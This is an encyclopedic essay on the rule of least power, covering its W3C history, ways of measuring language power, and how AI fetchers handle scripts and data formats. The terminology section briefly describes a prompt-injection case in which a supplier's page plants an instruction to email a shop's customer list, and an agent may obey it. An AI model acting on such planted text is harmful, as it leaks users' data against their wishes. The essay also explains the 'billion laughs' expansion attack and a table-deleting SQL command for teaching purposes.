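# The rule of least power: choosing the weakest sufficient language, and its use to constrain AI-generated code

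## The rule of least power: its wording, origin and limits

The rule of least power is the software design principle that people should choose the least powerful computer language that can do a given job. Power here roughly means how much a language can express or compute, though people disagree about what the word covers. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, set out the rule in a personal note dated 1998. In 2006 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's technical standards, published a longer version.

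Suppose a shop wants to put its price list on the web. It could write the list as a table in HTML, the markup language of web pages, with each product and price in its own cell, or it could publish a page with an empty body and a JavaScript program that builds the same table whenever someone opens the page. Customers see the same prices either way, but the second page is much harder for other programs to read. A search engine's crawler, which collects pages for the index, has a decent chance of picking the prices out of the HTML table. On the second page it can't find any prices until the script has run, and no crawler can work out in every case whether a script will ever finish. The example comes from Noah Mendelsohn (2012), who edited the W3C version of the rule with Berners-Lee. Mendelsohn wanted publishers to notice that using JavaScript often has drawbacks, but he wasn't telling them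 to avoid it.

### From a personal note to a W3C finding

The original text is a section of *Principles of Design*, a web page of design maxims that Berners-Lee (1998) marked as a first draft and "personal view only". He wrote that computer scientists had spent the 1960s to the 1980s making languages as powerful as they could, but that there were now reasons to pick the least powerful, because the weaker the language that holds some data, the more uses people can find for that data. If data is written in a simple form, anyone can write a program to analyse it. He gave HTML as an example, writing "I chose HTML not to be a programming language" because he wanted different programs to do different things with a page, such as changing its appearance, extracting a table of contents or indexing it. He also acknowledged the appeal of a language at the powerful end of the scale, which he described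 as "a door to uses bounded only by the imagination of the programmer".

1998 is a reasonable date for the idea, though some of the wording may be later. In a 2005 message, Berners-Lee said he thought he had added the section in January 2002. But the version log he attached, which is preserved in harry's reply, *Re: Initial Draft Finding on Principle of Least Power* (2005), shows that the section's heading and its closing lines about HTML were in place by 9 September 1999. A copy of his note that someone mailed to another standards list in October 2001 contains the whole argument. He also recalled raising the idea in *Evolvability* (1998), a conference keynote he gave that April.

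The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), a small committee that looks after the overall design of the web, took up the note in June 2005, after its members noticed that their main document on web architecture contained no such principle. Dan Connolly, a TAG member, listed the review as a "Security item", although the note's argument was about reuse. That August, Mendelsohn (2005) and Norman Walsh both endorsed Berners-Lee's text. Roy Fielding (2005), in *Re: Principle of Least Power*, also liked the idea but could not think of the more descriptive name he wanted for it. In December, according to W3C's *TAG face-to-face meeting, 5-6 December 2005* (2005), the group resolved to turn the section into a "finding", with Mendelsohn as editor. A TAG finding is the group's considered opinion on a design question, and web software does not have to conform to it.

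Mendelsohn's first draft (W3C, 2005) ended with a list of open questions. One was whether the rule was a principle, since Fielding thought it was not. Another concerned Berners-Lee's earlier statement that a Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page, "cannot be analyzed at all". Mendelsohn thought this "a bit strong", and the final text contains only the weaker claim that people usually cannot predict an applet's results in advance.

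The group approved the finding on 14 February 2006. According to the minutes, which Connolly (2006) circulated in *TAG Weekly*, Henry Thompson asked why they did not just say that Occam's razor applies to computers too. He also objected that Prolog, a language for logical deduction, is as powerful as any language can be and yet "dead easy to analyze". Mendelsohn answered that nobody knows, in general, whether a program in such a language will finish, and that a list of names and values never poses that problem. Thompson was probably thinking of the programs people actually write in Prolog, and Mendelsohn of every program they could write. Thompson recorded some discomfort but did not block the text. Vincent Quint (2006), the group's co-chair, announced the finding in March.

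### The text of 2006

*The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) is about two pages long and sets two sentences apart from the rest. The first, labelled "Principle", is "Powerful languages inhibit information reuse." The second, labelled "Good Practice", is "Use the least powerful language suitable for expressing information ..." Later readers tended to drop "on the World Wide Web".

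Early drafts had only the instruction, without the Principle. At a meeting in January 2006, Connolly asked why the text did not state a principle, and Berners-Lee agreed that it should (W3C, *minutes 30 Jan for review*, 2006). He suggested saying that the more powerful the language, the less reusable the information. Connolly (2006) did not much like the negative wording that Mendelsohn settled on, but separating the Principle from the Good Practice was a good idea. Evidence can count for or against the Principle, but a designer who accepts it has reason to follow the Good Practice only if they also believe that reuse is worth more than whatever the weaker language gives up. For example, someone building a game that nobody will want to index can accept the Principle and ignore the advice.

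Between the two sentences, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn rank languages by power. The most powerful are *Turing-complete*, which means they can express any computation a computer can perform, including ones that never end.

| Rung | Examples in the finding | What people use them for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | HTML, Dublin Core metadata, the contents of most databases | Stating facts and labels, as on a library card |
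| Limited logic | Access control lists, content negotiation, regular expressions | Saying who may open a file, which format a browser prefers, or what pattern a piece of text must match |
| Nearly Turing-complete | PDF, some versions of SQL | Page layout, database queries |
| Turing-complete, though users are led away from using them that way | XSLT, fuller versions of SQL | Converting documents from one form to another, heavier database work |
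| Functional and Turing-complete | Haskell | General programs, built out of mathematical functions |
| Imperative and Turing-complete | Java, JavaScript, C | General programs, built out of commands that run in order |

SQL appears on two rungs because its 1992 version is not Turing-complete and its 1999 version is, as harry pointed out during the drafting. The languages on the last three rungs can all compute the same things, which is one of the difficulties with the word "power".

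The argument for weaker languages is that their programs are easier to predict. Anyone can tell what a program that prints "2+2" will do, but a reader typically has to run an arbitrary program in a Turing-complete language to find out what it does, and that may take a very long time. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn add briefly that weaker languages are usually easier to secure. They decline to define power rigorously, and note that other features, such as convoluted syntax, can also hinder a reader.

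Some languages come in families, with a small language that is easy to analyse and a larger one that can do more, so a designer doesn't always have to choose between unrelated languages. JSON, a common format for exchanging data, is a subset of JavaScript that keeps the notation for writing values and leaves out everything that computes. Both a program that reads only JSON and a full JavaScript program can use a JSON file.

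The editors concede that the language must be powerful enough to solve the problem, and that people who work around one that is too limited can end up with something more complex and less clear than if they had used the more powerful language. If the shop has to show prices in each visitor's currency at today's exchange rate, a fixed table is not enough, and listing every price in forty currencies to avoid a script would be worse than using one. The editors also accept that the more powerful language may be an established standard when the weaker one is not. And a programmer can use a powerful language in a simple way that leaves the information easy to see, for example by starting a script with a plain list of products and prices, followed by the code that uses it.

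### A rule about publishing, or about everything

In *The Rule of Least Power* (June 2012), Roger Costello recommended the rule to a mailing list about XML Schema, a language for stating what a structured document may contain. He paraphrased it as advice to "choose the least powerful way" whenever there are several suitable ways "to implement something". His example was a field that must hold red, white or blue. Someone writing a schema can list the three values, write a regular expression that matches them, or write a test in XPath, a more powerful query language. All three versions accept the same documents, but a program that needs to know the permitted colours, perhaps to fill a drop-down menu, can read them directly from the list. With the other two versions, it first has to analyse the regular expression or the XPath.

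Michael Kay (2012) was "very uncomfortable" with this as a principle of architecture. He argued that much of software design consists of leaving room for requirements nobody has yet, and that the rule could justify poor decisions such as exchanging data in a plain text file instead of XML. Kevin Braun (2012) replied that the W3C finding addressed only the narrower question of how to keep information on the web reusable, and was not meant as guidance on anything else. Mendelsohn answered, "That's exactly right", and said he was troubled that people in the thread were criticising the finding for things it did not contain. He called Costello's paraphrase "way too strong".

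Costello's colour example still holds after the correction, because a schema published on the web is a constraint, and the Good Practice explicitly covers constraints. The problem is the general statement he drew from the example, and Kay's worry about headroom still counts against that statement.

Pete Cordell (2012) then remarked that the caveats Mendelsohn had quoted seemed to turn the rule into a guideline. He also doubted that weaker is always simpler. People can write static data in XML, JSON, or the still plainer .ini and CSV formats, but a world that uses all four is more complicated than one that uses only XML. Mendelsohn replied in *Re: The Rule of Least Power* (2012) that the ladder mainly measures computational power. All four formats sit at the bottom of it, so the finding is nearly neutral between them. This answers Cordell's second objection but not his first. Because the Good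 Practice contains the word "usually" and is followed by a list of countervailing factors, it works as a default. A publisher who picks the stronger language ought to be able to name what the weaker one could not do.

The broad version of the rule also appears outside the web. C2 Wiki's *Principle Of Least Power* quotes a parallel maxim from the textbook *Concepts, Techniques, and Models of Computer Programming*, which tells programmers to use, for each component, "the least expressive model that results in a natural program". The maxim's test is whether the program reads naturally, and it mentions neither the web nor the reuse of data by strangers. In practice, even web developers moved toward more powerful languages. Jeff Atwood's *The Principle of Least Power* (2007) offered the half-joking corollary that people will eventually use JavaScript to write every application that can be written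 in it.

The narrow and broad versions of the rule need to be tested separately. Evidence that crawlers read tables better than scripts supports the narrow rule, but it has little bearing on uses of the broad rule, such as deciding which language a company should use for its server settings or which language an AI system should be required to write in.

### Some terms, with the price list as an example

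An *interpreter* is the software that reads a program or document and carries it out. For the shop's page, it is the visitor's browser. A *declarative* language states a fact or a desired result and leaves the steps to the interpreter. The HTML table is declarative because it gives the price of a lamp as $40 and leaves the browser to work out where to put the cell on the screen. The JavaScript version spells out steps, such as making a row, making a cell and putting "$40" in it. Plain HTML cannot repeat anything, but JavaScript is *Turing-complete*, so a programmer can tell it to repeat a step until some condition holds. If the condition never holds, the page freezes.

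*Static analysis* means establishing facts about a program without running it. For example, the shop's owner might use a tool that searches the text of the script for web addresses and flags unfamiliar ones. This is a crude form of static analysis because it can miss addresses that the script assembles from pieces while it runs. A *domain-specific language* is a small language built for one kind of task, such as SQL for database work. A single line of SQL can fetch every product under $50. A *sandbox* limits what a running program can reach, whatever language it is written in. Browsers run scripts in a sandbox, so the shop's script can redraw the shop's page but cannot read the files on the visitor's disk.

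A *language model* is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can write the HTML table of prices about as easily as the script, so somebody has to decide which it may write. An *agent* is a language model that acts through software tools over several steps. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, describes the coding agents of 2026 as running commands, installing packages, editing files and using the network on their own, often with the full permissions of the developer who started them.

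An agent acts by making *tool calls*. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, such as "look up price" and "desk lamp", and ordinary software performs the lookup and returns the result. *Prompt injection* is text in material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and one supplier has hidden a sentence in its page telling AI systems to email it the shop's customer list. An agent with an email tool may do so, because the model receives the owner's request and the supplier's page as one run of text and can't reliably tell which parts to follow.

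## What it means for one language to be more powerful than another

The W3C ranks Haskell and C differently in power although they can compute the same things, so its ranking must reflect something besides computation. People who call a language powerful may mean that it can compute more, that a programmer can say something in it without rewriting the rest of the program, that its programs can use more time and memory, or that its programs can do more to the outside world. *Expressive power* is the range of things that people can state or compute in a language. A program's *authority* is what it can affect when it runs, such as files, networks, accounts and money.

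### What a language can compute

Theorists use "language" to mean any set of texts, such as all correctly written prices. They compare computing power by the kind of machine needed to tell whether a text belongs to a language. A *regular* language needs only a machine with a fixed number of states, which reads the text one symbol at a time and finishes in either a "yes" state or a "no" state. Regular expressions describe exactly the regular languages. The shop could use a regular expression to check that every price has a dollar sign, some digits, a point and two more digits.

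Such a machine can't count without limit. *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer* (matklad, 2024) proves this with texts that have a 1 with the same number of 0s on each side, such as 010 and 00100. Suppose a machine with fewer than a million states could recognise exactly these texts. If it reads a million 0s, a 1 and another million 0s, it must enter some state twice during the first million, so it has gone round a loop. If we repeat the 0s that took it round the loop, the machine goes round once more, then carries on as before and still accepts the text, although the two sides no longer match.

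The machine can solve this problem with a *stack*, a pile of symbols that it can add to or take from only at the top. It adds a symbol for every 0 before the 1 and removes one for every 0 after it, and the sides match if the stack runs out exactly at the end of the input. A machine with one stack can recognise the *context-free* languages, which include brackets nested to any depth. A machine with two stacks is as capable as a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. One stack holds the tape to the left of the reading position and the other the tape to the right. Languages that can express every computation a Turing machine can perform are called Turing-complete.

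It isn't always obvious which languages are Turing-complete. Berners-Lee had assumed that SQL wasn't, then seemed to remember someone telling him that it was. In his note, he adds "I am told" to the statement that PostScript, a language for describing printed pages, is Turing-complete and PDF isn't.

### Languages in which every program ends

Some languages guarantee that every program finishes, and they can do far more than that restriction suggests. The computer scientist David Turner designed one in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995). A functional program is a set of equations that define mathematical functions, but Turner complained that in existing languages the equations were not quite true. A programmer could not even rely on *e* − *e* = 0, because computing *e* might never finish.

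Turner proposed restrictions that a compiler can check from the text of a program. Every basic operation must give an answer for every input, so 0/0 is defined as 0. A function may call itself only on a piece of its input. For example, a function given a list may call itself on the rest of the list, and one given the number *n* may call itself on *n* − 1. The input shrinks with every call, so the calls eventually stop. Another restriction, on the definitions of data types, rules out a further way to write a computation that never ends. Turner's *Total Functional Programming* (2004) used the name still in use, in which *total* means that every function gives an answer for every input.

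Some familiar programs break these rules and need rewriting. A fast way to raise *x* to the power *n* is to square *x* and halve *n* at each step, but the rules allow a step from *n* to *n* − 1, not to *n*/2. Turner's version is just as fast and works through a list of *n*'s binary digits instead. The rules also exclude quicksort, a common sorting method, but they allow treesort, which can make the same comparisons. Turner estimated that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already obey the rules. He conjectured that programmers could rewrite the rest without losing speed, though he found Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor hard to express naturally.

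Turner's language is not Turing-complete, but the functions it leaves out are exotic. Turner cites a result by the logician Kurt Gödel, which implies that a programmer can write any function if the usual first-order axioms for numbers and other data are enough to prove that it always gives an answer. That includes Ackermann's function, which grows too fast to be computed with simple counted loops alone. An operating system is a harder case because it should never finish. To allow such programs, Turner added *codata*, a separate type for endless streams, and required that a program producing a stream always deliver the next item.

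matklad reaches a similar conclusion with a weaker language, in which the only loop repeats a number of times that is fixed before it starts. A programmer can write one step of any Turing machine in this language, and then repeat the step as many times as the original program could possibly need. The weaker language can therefore compute anything that a Turing-complete program computes in fewer than 2^(2^*N*) steps, where *N* is the size of the input. For an input of size 10, that limit is a number with 309 digits. So a programmer who gives up Turing-completeness loses almost nothing they would want to compute, although they may lose a good deal of convenience.

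### What a programmer can say without rewriting the program

Matthias Felleisen's *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages* (1991) proposes a way to measure something close to convenience. Felleisen considered it useless to compare general-purpose languages by what they can compute, since nearly all of them can compute the same things. Under his test, adding a construct to a language makes it more expressive if removing that construct from a program forces "a global reorganization of the entire program".

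More exactly, the smaller language can express the construct if there is a mechanical translation from the larger language into the smaller one that meets three conditions:

- It turns every complete program into a complete program.
- It keeps every construct that the languages share, and translates only the parts inside.
- The translated program finishes if and only if the original does.

A stricter version, *macro expressibility*, also requires the translation to replace each use of the construct with a fixed template filled with the construct's translated parts.

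Some languages have a loop written "repeat *s* until *e*", which runs *s* and then keeps running it until *e* is true. A programmer who has only "while" can write "*s*; while not *e* do *s*" instead, without changing the rest of the program. "Repeat" therefore adds no expressive power to a language with "while".

Assignment, the instruction that changes the value of a variable, does add power. Felleisen's example is a procedure that handles transactions and has to count them. With assignment, the procedure can keep a private counter and add one each time it runs, and the rest of the program stays the same. Without it, the procedure has nowhere to keep the count, so every piece of code that calls it has to pass in the current count and receive the new one along with the result. Both versions compute the same thing, but adding the counter without assignment requires edits throughout the program.

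Assignment also rules out some simplifications. In the language without it, calling a function on 0 twice and throwing away the first result is the same as calling it once. With assignment, the first call may have changed something, so removing it may change what the program does. Felleisen proved that whenever a construct breaks an equivalence of this kind, the smaller language cannot macro-express it. This result resembles the W3C's claim that powerful languages inhibit reuse, but is precise enough to prove. Expressive power can also increase without breaking any equivalence, as it does when an instruction to stop the whole program is added to a version of Scheme that Felleisen describes.

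Weak languages can also make programs harder to read. Someone checking the version without assignment has to look at every call to see whether the program counts its transactions. Felleisen conjectured that programs in more expressive languages, if they use the extra constructs sensibly, contain fewer of these repeated patterns, which make code harder for both people and program-processing software to understand. If he was right, choosing the weaker language may defeat the rule's purpose by making programs harder to analyse.

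Felleisen's test does not rank every pair of languages, either. In some languages the computer evaluates an argument before the procedure that receives it starts (*call by value*), and in others it waits until the procedure uses the argument (*call by name*). Felleisen took two small functional languages, each with only one of these methods, and proved that neither could express the other's. He then added the same instruction to both, one that evaluates two expressions in order and discards the first result. This made the call-by-name language the more powerful of the two, because it could now express call by value, while the call-by-value language could already imitate the new instruction and so gained nothing.

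### What a program can cost

Knowing that a program will finish doesn't help much if it takes a billion years. Even a notation for documents, such as XML, can have this problem. An XML author can define an *entity*, an abbreviation that the software reading the document replaces with longer text. Entities may contain other entities, but the XML standard forbids an entity from referring to itself, directly or indirectly, so the replacement always ends.

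In the attack called "billion laughs", the author defines ten entities. The first, lol0, stands for the text "lol". Then lol1 stands for ten copies of lol0, lol2 for ten copies of lol1, and so on up to lol9. The body of the document contains nothing except one use of lol9. Software that expands it gets

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10^9 = 1,000,000,000

copies of "lol". That makes three billion characters, or about 3 gigabytes at one byte per character, from a file of less than a thousand characters. One more level would add about 80 characters to the file and bring the result to 30 gigabytes.

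matklad recommends two defences against runaway cost. The designer of a language can make the work obviously proportional to the length of the input, as it is for a machine with a fixed number of states. Or the interpreter can count basic steps and stop the program when it reaches a limit. Counting works just as well for a Turing-complete language, and it stops a program that would run forever at the same point as one that would run for a billion years.

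The weaker language is still more predictable. Anyone can calculate the expanded size of the "billion laughs" document by multiplying nine tens together, without expanding it, whereas no method can predict the output of every JavaScript program.

### What a program can affect

The SQL statement "DROP TABLE prices" deletes a shop's price table, and it already exists in the 1992 version of SQL, which is not Turing-complete. A program written in a Turing-complete language might search for prime numbers until someone stops it, but if it takes no input and can only return an answer, the worst it can do is waste time and memory. This assumes that its interpreter has no bug an attacker could exploit, and that nobody acts on the answer without checking it. If the answer is the text "DROP TABLE prices" and other software passes it to the database, the database will delete the table.

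Authority depends largely on whoever runs the program. The shop's administrator can give its website a database account that may read tables but not delete them, and the same line of SQL will then fail. A language can also set an upper limit on authority. A regular expression cannot name a file, so nobody can accidentally let one delete a file.

Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn illustrated the claim that weaker languages are easier to secure by contrasting a bug-free regular expression processor with the more general machinery behind C++. But regular expressions are limited both in what they can compute and in what they can access outside themselves, so the example doesn't show how much each limit helps. According to matklad, the way to keep secrets such as access tokens from an attacker is to withhold general input and output from the language, which a designer can do even if the language is Turing-complete.

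| Program or document | Computing power of its language | Cost | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression that checks a price | Regular | One step per character, on a machine with a fixed number of states | None |
| "Billion laughs" document | Not Turing-complete | Always ends, after producing about 3 gigabytes | None |
| "DROP TABLE prices" in 1992 SQL | Not Turing-complete | One short command | Can delete the shop's data |
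| Search for primes with no input and no output except an answer | Turing-complete | No limit, unless someone sets one | None |

No single order from weak to strong fits this table. The search for primes ranks highest by computing power, and DROP TABLE ranks highest by authority. Felleisen's test leaves some pairs of languages unranked even without considering resource use or authority. A designer who wants to use the least powerful language therefore first has to decide which kind of power to reduce.

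The rule of least power differs from *least privilege*, a principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, though people sometimes confuse the two. Least privilege limits authority by giving every program and user only the privileges they need for the job. The rule of least power, at least as the W3C worded it, limits the choice of language. A designer can follow either one and ignore the other. The shop's JavaScript in a tightly closed sandbox follows least privilege even if a plain table would have been enough. A one-line SQL query sent from an administrator's account may use the weakest suitable language, but with far more authority than it needs.

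Simplicity is different from power. In his note, Berners-Lee called a language simpler if it "uses fewer basic elements to achieve the same power". This definition compares languages of equal power, so it can't be a reason to choose a weaker one. Some very simple languages are also as powerful as any. The lambda calculus, on which Felleisen based his examples, is Turing-complete with only variables, functions and the application of a function to an argument. HTML is much less powerful, since it computes nothing, but it has dozens of kinds of element.

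### How readers of the W3C drafts took the ranking

The first draft of the finding placed Haskell, a functional language, below Java, JavaScript and C. Harry Halpin (2005) warned that this would offend functional programmers, "who would argue the *exact* opposite". Graham Klyne, who admitted to a bias, liked the passage, which he took to mean that Haskell was no less powerful but that programs in it were easier to analyse. Mendelsohn said he had intended this meaning and was a bit disappointed by Halpin's reaction. Halpin explained that he had read the list as a ranking by Turing-completeness and something more subtle, perhaps ease of analysis, and said that "power" was hard to pin down.

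In *W3C discussion*, Klyne asked a Haskell mailing list whether functional programs really are easier to analyse than C programs, and what that could mean. Shae Matijs Erisson, the only person to reply, didn't object to the ranking, but wondered about a language in which everything finishes except a single outer loop, which is close to Turner's idea.

The final text of the finding keeps Haskell where it was, but a later passage says that all Turing-complete languages have equal expressive power and that functional ones may be easier to analyse. It recommends the "least powerful or most easily analyzed language variant" that suits the purpose. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn accepted with that "or" that there were two scales, expressive power and ease of analysis. A language can therefore be chosen because it is easier to analyse, even if it can compute as much as the alternatives.

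Pat Hayes (2006), a specialist in the logical representation of knowledge, objected to the first scale after the finding came out. He agreed that information is harder to get at in JavaScript than in HTML, but was puzzled that the finding used the theory of computing to explain this. Hayes argued that how much a language can describe and how much it can compute are separate hierarchies. Some very inexpressive languages are Turing-complete, while first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", can describe things that no program can compute. He also doubted that asking about HTML's computing power was meaningful. Mendelsohn replied by quoting the finding's disclaimer that it did not try to characterise power rigorously. The disclaimer describes the text fairly but doesn't answer the objection, because the finding still uses Turing-completeness to explain why analysis is hard. Hayes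 thought the underlying idea, that publishers should make information available "up front", would need new foundational work.

Len Bullard (2006) called the rule a principle "of politeness in a communicative context", not one of computer science. He said that the philosopher Paul Grice had argued the point better in his maxims of conversation, which include the advice to say as much as the listener needs and no more. Halpin answered that a publisher on the web never knows how much will be necessary. Hayes suggested that Grice would then tell the publisher to supply anything that might be relevant.

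Bullard is partly right. A crawler's difficulty with a script is a fact about computation that good manners can't change, but whether the shop should avoid causing that difficulty is a question about how to treat strangers. He also argued that publishers make data reusable by stripping out their intentions, so the least powerful form is open to the most interpretations. The finding hardly discusses this drawback. If the shop lists a lamp at $40 in its table but leaves out whether that includes tax, a comparison site has to guess. A program from the shop that calculates the final bill would remove the ambiguity, but the site could do much less with it.

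## Reuse: the original argument, tested on web standards

Berners-Lee's argument for weak languages has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Publishers cannot foresee every use that other people will find for their information.
2. Other people's programs can use only the information they can interpret.
3. Weaker languages are easier for programs to interpret.
4. Information in a weaker language will therefore serve more uses.

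His example is a page of weather data, which the publisher could write in RDF or show in a Java applet. RDF (Resource Description Framework) is a W3C language that states each fact as a thing, one of its properties, and the value of that property. Suppose a weather office uses RDF to publish noon temperatures of 4, 7 and 1 degrees for three days. A farmer can write a program that finds every value marked as a noon temperature and calculates the average, (4 + 7 + 1) / 3 = 4, although the office never planned for this use. Another program can plot the same values or compare them with a record of frost damage.

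An applet might show the temperatures on a map, with a slider for choosing the day. The farmer's program can't search it for values marked as temperatures, because the applet's author doesn't have to mark them. The applet may fetch the temperatures from a server in a private format and draw them as coloured dots. The program would then have to run the applet, move the slider to each day and work out the temperature from the colour.

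The argument assumes that both versions contain the same information. If the office publishes only monthly averages in RDF, while its applet shows every hourly reading, the applet may well be more useful to the farmer. The conclusion also doesn't specify who benefits from the extra uses. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI-written summary in only 1% of cases. A shop still gains if such a summary repeats its prices, but a newspaper that depends on visitors may prefer its pages to be hard to reuse.

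People can no longer use the applet either. Years ago, browser makers dropped the plug-in that ran applets, whereas a plain HTML page from 1998 still opens.

### Which crawlers run scripts

Of the argument's premises, technology could most easily overturn the claim that weaker languages are easier to interpret. If a search engine can run a page's scripts and read the result, the publisher has less reason to avoid scripts. Advanced Web Ranking's *Trust the Log, Not the Chatbot* describes a rendering service that now runs a page's scripts before Google indexes the page. Gaylard's *How AI Crawlers Read Websites and Why Your Content Might Be Hidden* (2026) says that Bing's and Apple's crawlers run JavaScript too. So a shop that builds its price list with a script can still get its prices into the main search engines.

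Most AI assistants would miss them. When a user asks about a page, the assistant uses a *fetcher*, a program that downloads the page and passes its text to the language model. Vercel's *The rise of the AI crawler*, a study of server logs from late 2024, found that no crawler or fetcher from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, ByteDance or Perplexity ran JavaScript.

Chen and colleagues tested this directly in the autumn of 2026. They hid unguessable codes in web pages and asked the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report them. All three services returned every code in plain HTML but none that a script had to unscramble. When the script was in a separate file, none of the services downloaded it.

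Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Render Your JavaScript when Grounding?* covers more assistants, with one prompt each. The test page's HTML contained a false reference number, which a script replaced with the real one after requesting it from the server. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and four other American assistants reported the false number. DeepSeek, ERNIE, Qwen, Kimi and Mistral reported the real one. One prompt is weak evidence about any particular assistant, but the server's log confirmed that those five had run the script. The log also showed that one of the machines behind Grok had run it, although Grok reported the false number.

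Gemini's failure is odd because a Google employee has said that Gemini uses the same rendering service as Google's crawler. Advanced Web Ranking's explanation is that Gemini can read a copy the crawler rendered earlier, but the test page was too new to have one. That fits the evidence, but the test didn't check it.

On a product page that Gaylard tested, a crawler that didn't run scripts received only 31% of the readable content and missed the price, specifications and reviews. Some sites detect AI crawlers and send them a page that the server has already filled in, but *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found this on only 0.2 to 0.6% of sites.

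So far the premise holds up fairly well. But Chen and colleagues also found that the same three services ignored some very weak languages. JSON-LD is a way of writing RDF-style facts in JSON, and is probably the closest that ordinary web pages come to Berners-Lee's weather example. About 40% of the popular homepages that Chen and colleagues checked contain some. Publishers put it inside an HTML script tag, even though it is only data. None of the services reported a code from it, probably because their fetchers discard everything inside script tags. (Search engines may still read it when they build their indexes.)

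OpenAI's fetcher also refused files in Markdown, XML and CSV. Chen and colleagues then served the same file under five labels. The fetcher read it when it was labeled HTML or plain text, and refused it when it was labeled Markdown, XML or CSV. Since the file never changed, the difficulty of interpreting it can't explain the refusals.

A weak language makes an interpreter easy to write, but someone still has to write and enable it. A publisher who wants strangers to reuse a price list today should probably put the prices in visible HTML, even though JSON-LD would identify them more precisely.

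### Models that can read code and use a browser

The argument still applies to language models. They can read a short script and say what it will display, but only if their fetcher passes it on. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the codes were in plain text in a block of data that a script copied onto the page. Any model that saw the block could have repeated the codes, but none of the three services did. Anthropic's newer fetching tool, which lets the model write a program to analyse the page, didn't find them either.

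Reading the code isn't always enough, even if the model gets all of it. In Search Engine World's test, the real number was in neither the HTML nor the script, so the only way to learn it was to send the request the script would have sent.

Agents that operate a browser avoid both problems. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes Claude for Chrome, an extension that works inside the user's browser, where scripts run as they do for a person. It can click, scroll, fill in forms and extract data. An agent like this could get temperatures from a modern version of the weather applet by moving the slider and reading the map, which contradicts Berners-Lee's statement that such a program "cannot be analyzed at all".

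This would be slow, though. To average a year of temperatures, the agent has to set the slider 365 times and read 365 maps, while a short program can compute the average from a table almost instantly. The agent also sees only the states of the page that it happens to try. If the map shows a storm warning only when someone zooms in on the coast, an agent that never zooms in will miss it. A program that reads the whole table is certain to have covered all the data in it.

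Extra processing by a model can also be expensive. On the same 8-kilobyte pages, Anthropic's service used roughly 8 to 22 times as many *tokens* (the pieces of text by which AI companies charge) with the tool that lets the model write programs as with the basic tool. The comparison put the newer tool at a disadvantage because it saves tokens by discarding irrelevant text, and the question needed codes from all over the page. Still, the basic tool answered just as well. Plain data keeps a real advantage, though a smaller one than in 1998, because language models can now do something that used to be impossible, but it costs more.

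### HTML, CSS and JavaScript

Most web pages use three languages. HTML describes the content, CSS (Cascading Style Sheets) sets how it looks, and JavaScript controls what happens when, for instance, a customer presses a button. The languages also differ in how browsers handle mistakes in them.

If the shop misspells the HTML tag that opens its price table, the browser ignores the tag it doesn't recognise, and customers see the products and prices run together. If the shop misspells a property in its CSS, the browser skips that property and applies the rest. If it leaves out a bracket in a script, the browser rejects the entire script, so a price list the script was supposed to build never appears.

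Designers choose how tolerant of errors a standard is, so the weakness of HTML and CSS doesn't by itself explain their tolerance. XML is just as weak as HTML, but its standard requires software to stop at the first syntax error, and JSON is strict too. Berners-Lee noted in 1998 that lax browsers encourage page writers to be careless. Weakness does make tolerance safer, though. A page that has lost one colour is still readable, whereas a program that skips one line and carries on might charge a customer twice.

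HTML and CSS have also taken over work that once needed scripts. A page can now have collapsible sections, pop-up panels, animations and form fields that reject a malformed email address, all without JavaScript. Chrome Status, Google's list of browser features, includes a recent example from Chrome 158, an HTML install element that lets a page offer to install a web app. A script can make the same offer by calling navigator.install(). An administrator's policy can disable both, so they have the same authority and differ only in language.

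When a feature moves into HTML, other software can recognise it. If a programmer uses the HTML element for collapsible sections, the browser can report to a screen reader for blind users that a section exists and how to open it. The screen reader may not get this information if the programmer hides the section with their own script.

But every such addition also makes the weaker language bigger, and CSS has become quite capable. Developers can use it to do arithmetic, store values in variables and apply different styles to screens of different widths. In 2025, Chrome added support for conditional expressions and custom functions. Hobbyists have used HTML and CSS to build Rule 110, a simple system of cells known to be Turing-complete, though a person has to keep clicking to move it forward.

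A browser working out a page's styles on its own will still finish, because CSS has no open-ended loops and a variable that refers to itself is invalid. But finishing can require an excessive amount of work, because variables that contain copies of other variables make the "billion laughs" attack possible again. The CSS standard therefore requires browsers to limit the length of a variable.

Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn called CSS "easily analyzed" in 2006. That is less true now, because a program may have to evaluate arithmetic and conditions to find the colour of a heading. These features let publishers do more without JavaScript, but they also give everyone who writes software to read CSS more to implement.

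### JSON

JSON, the part of JavaScript that can only write down values, is the clearest success for the reuse argument. The programmer Douglas Crockford described the format in the early 2000s. It has numbers, text, true and false, a symbol for "nothing", lists, and collections of named values. The weather office could publish its three temperatures as {"city": "Oslo", "noon": [4, 7, 1]}.

Choosing a weak language protects the recipient only if the recipient's interpreter is equally weak. Web programmers could adopt JSON easily because every browser already contained an interpreter for it, the one for JavaScript. At first many of them used that interpreter directly, by passing the JSON to eval, a function that runs any text as JavaScript. This lost much of the benefit, because an attacker who took over the weather office's server could send a command instead of temperatures, and the page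 would run it. The 2009 edition of the JavaScript standard added JSON.parse, a function that accepts only JSON.

(JSON wasn't quite a subset of JavaScript until 2019. It allowed two rare line-break characters inside text that JavaScript did not, so a few valid JSON files caused errors when someone ran them as code.)

Nearly every programming language now has a JSON reader, and programmers use the format for things that have little to do with web pages, including the interface descriptions that some AI agents send to apps. All three services that Chen and colleagues tested could read a JSON file they fetched directly.

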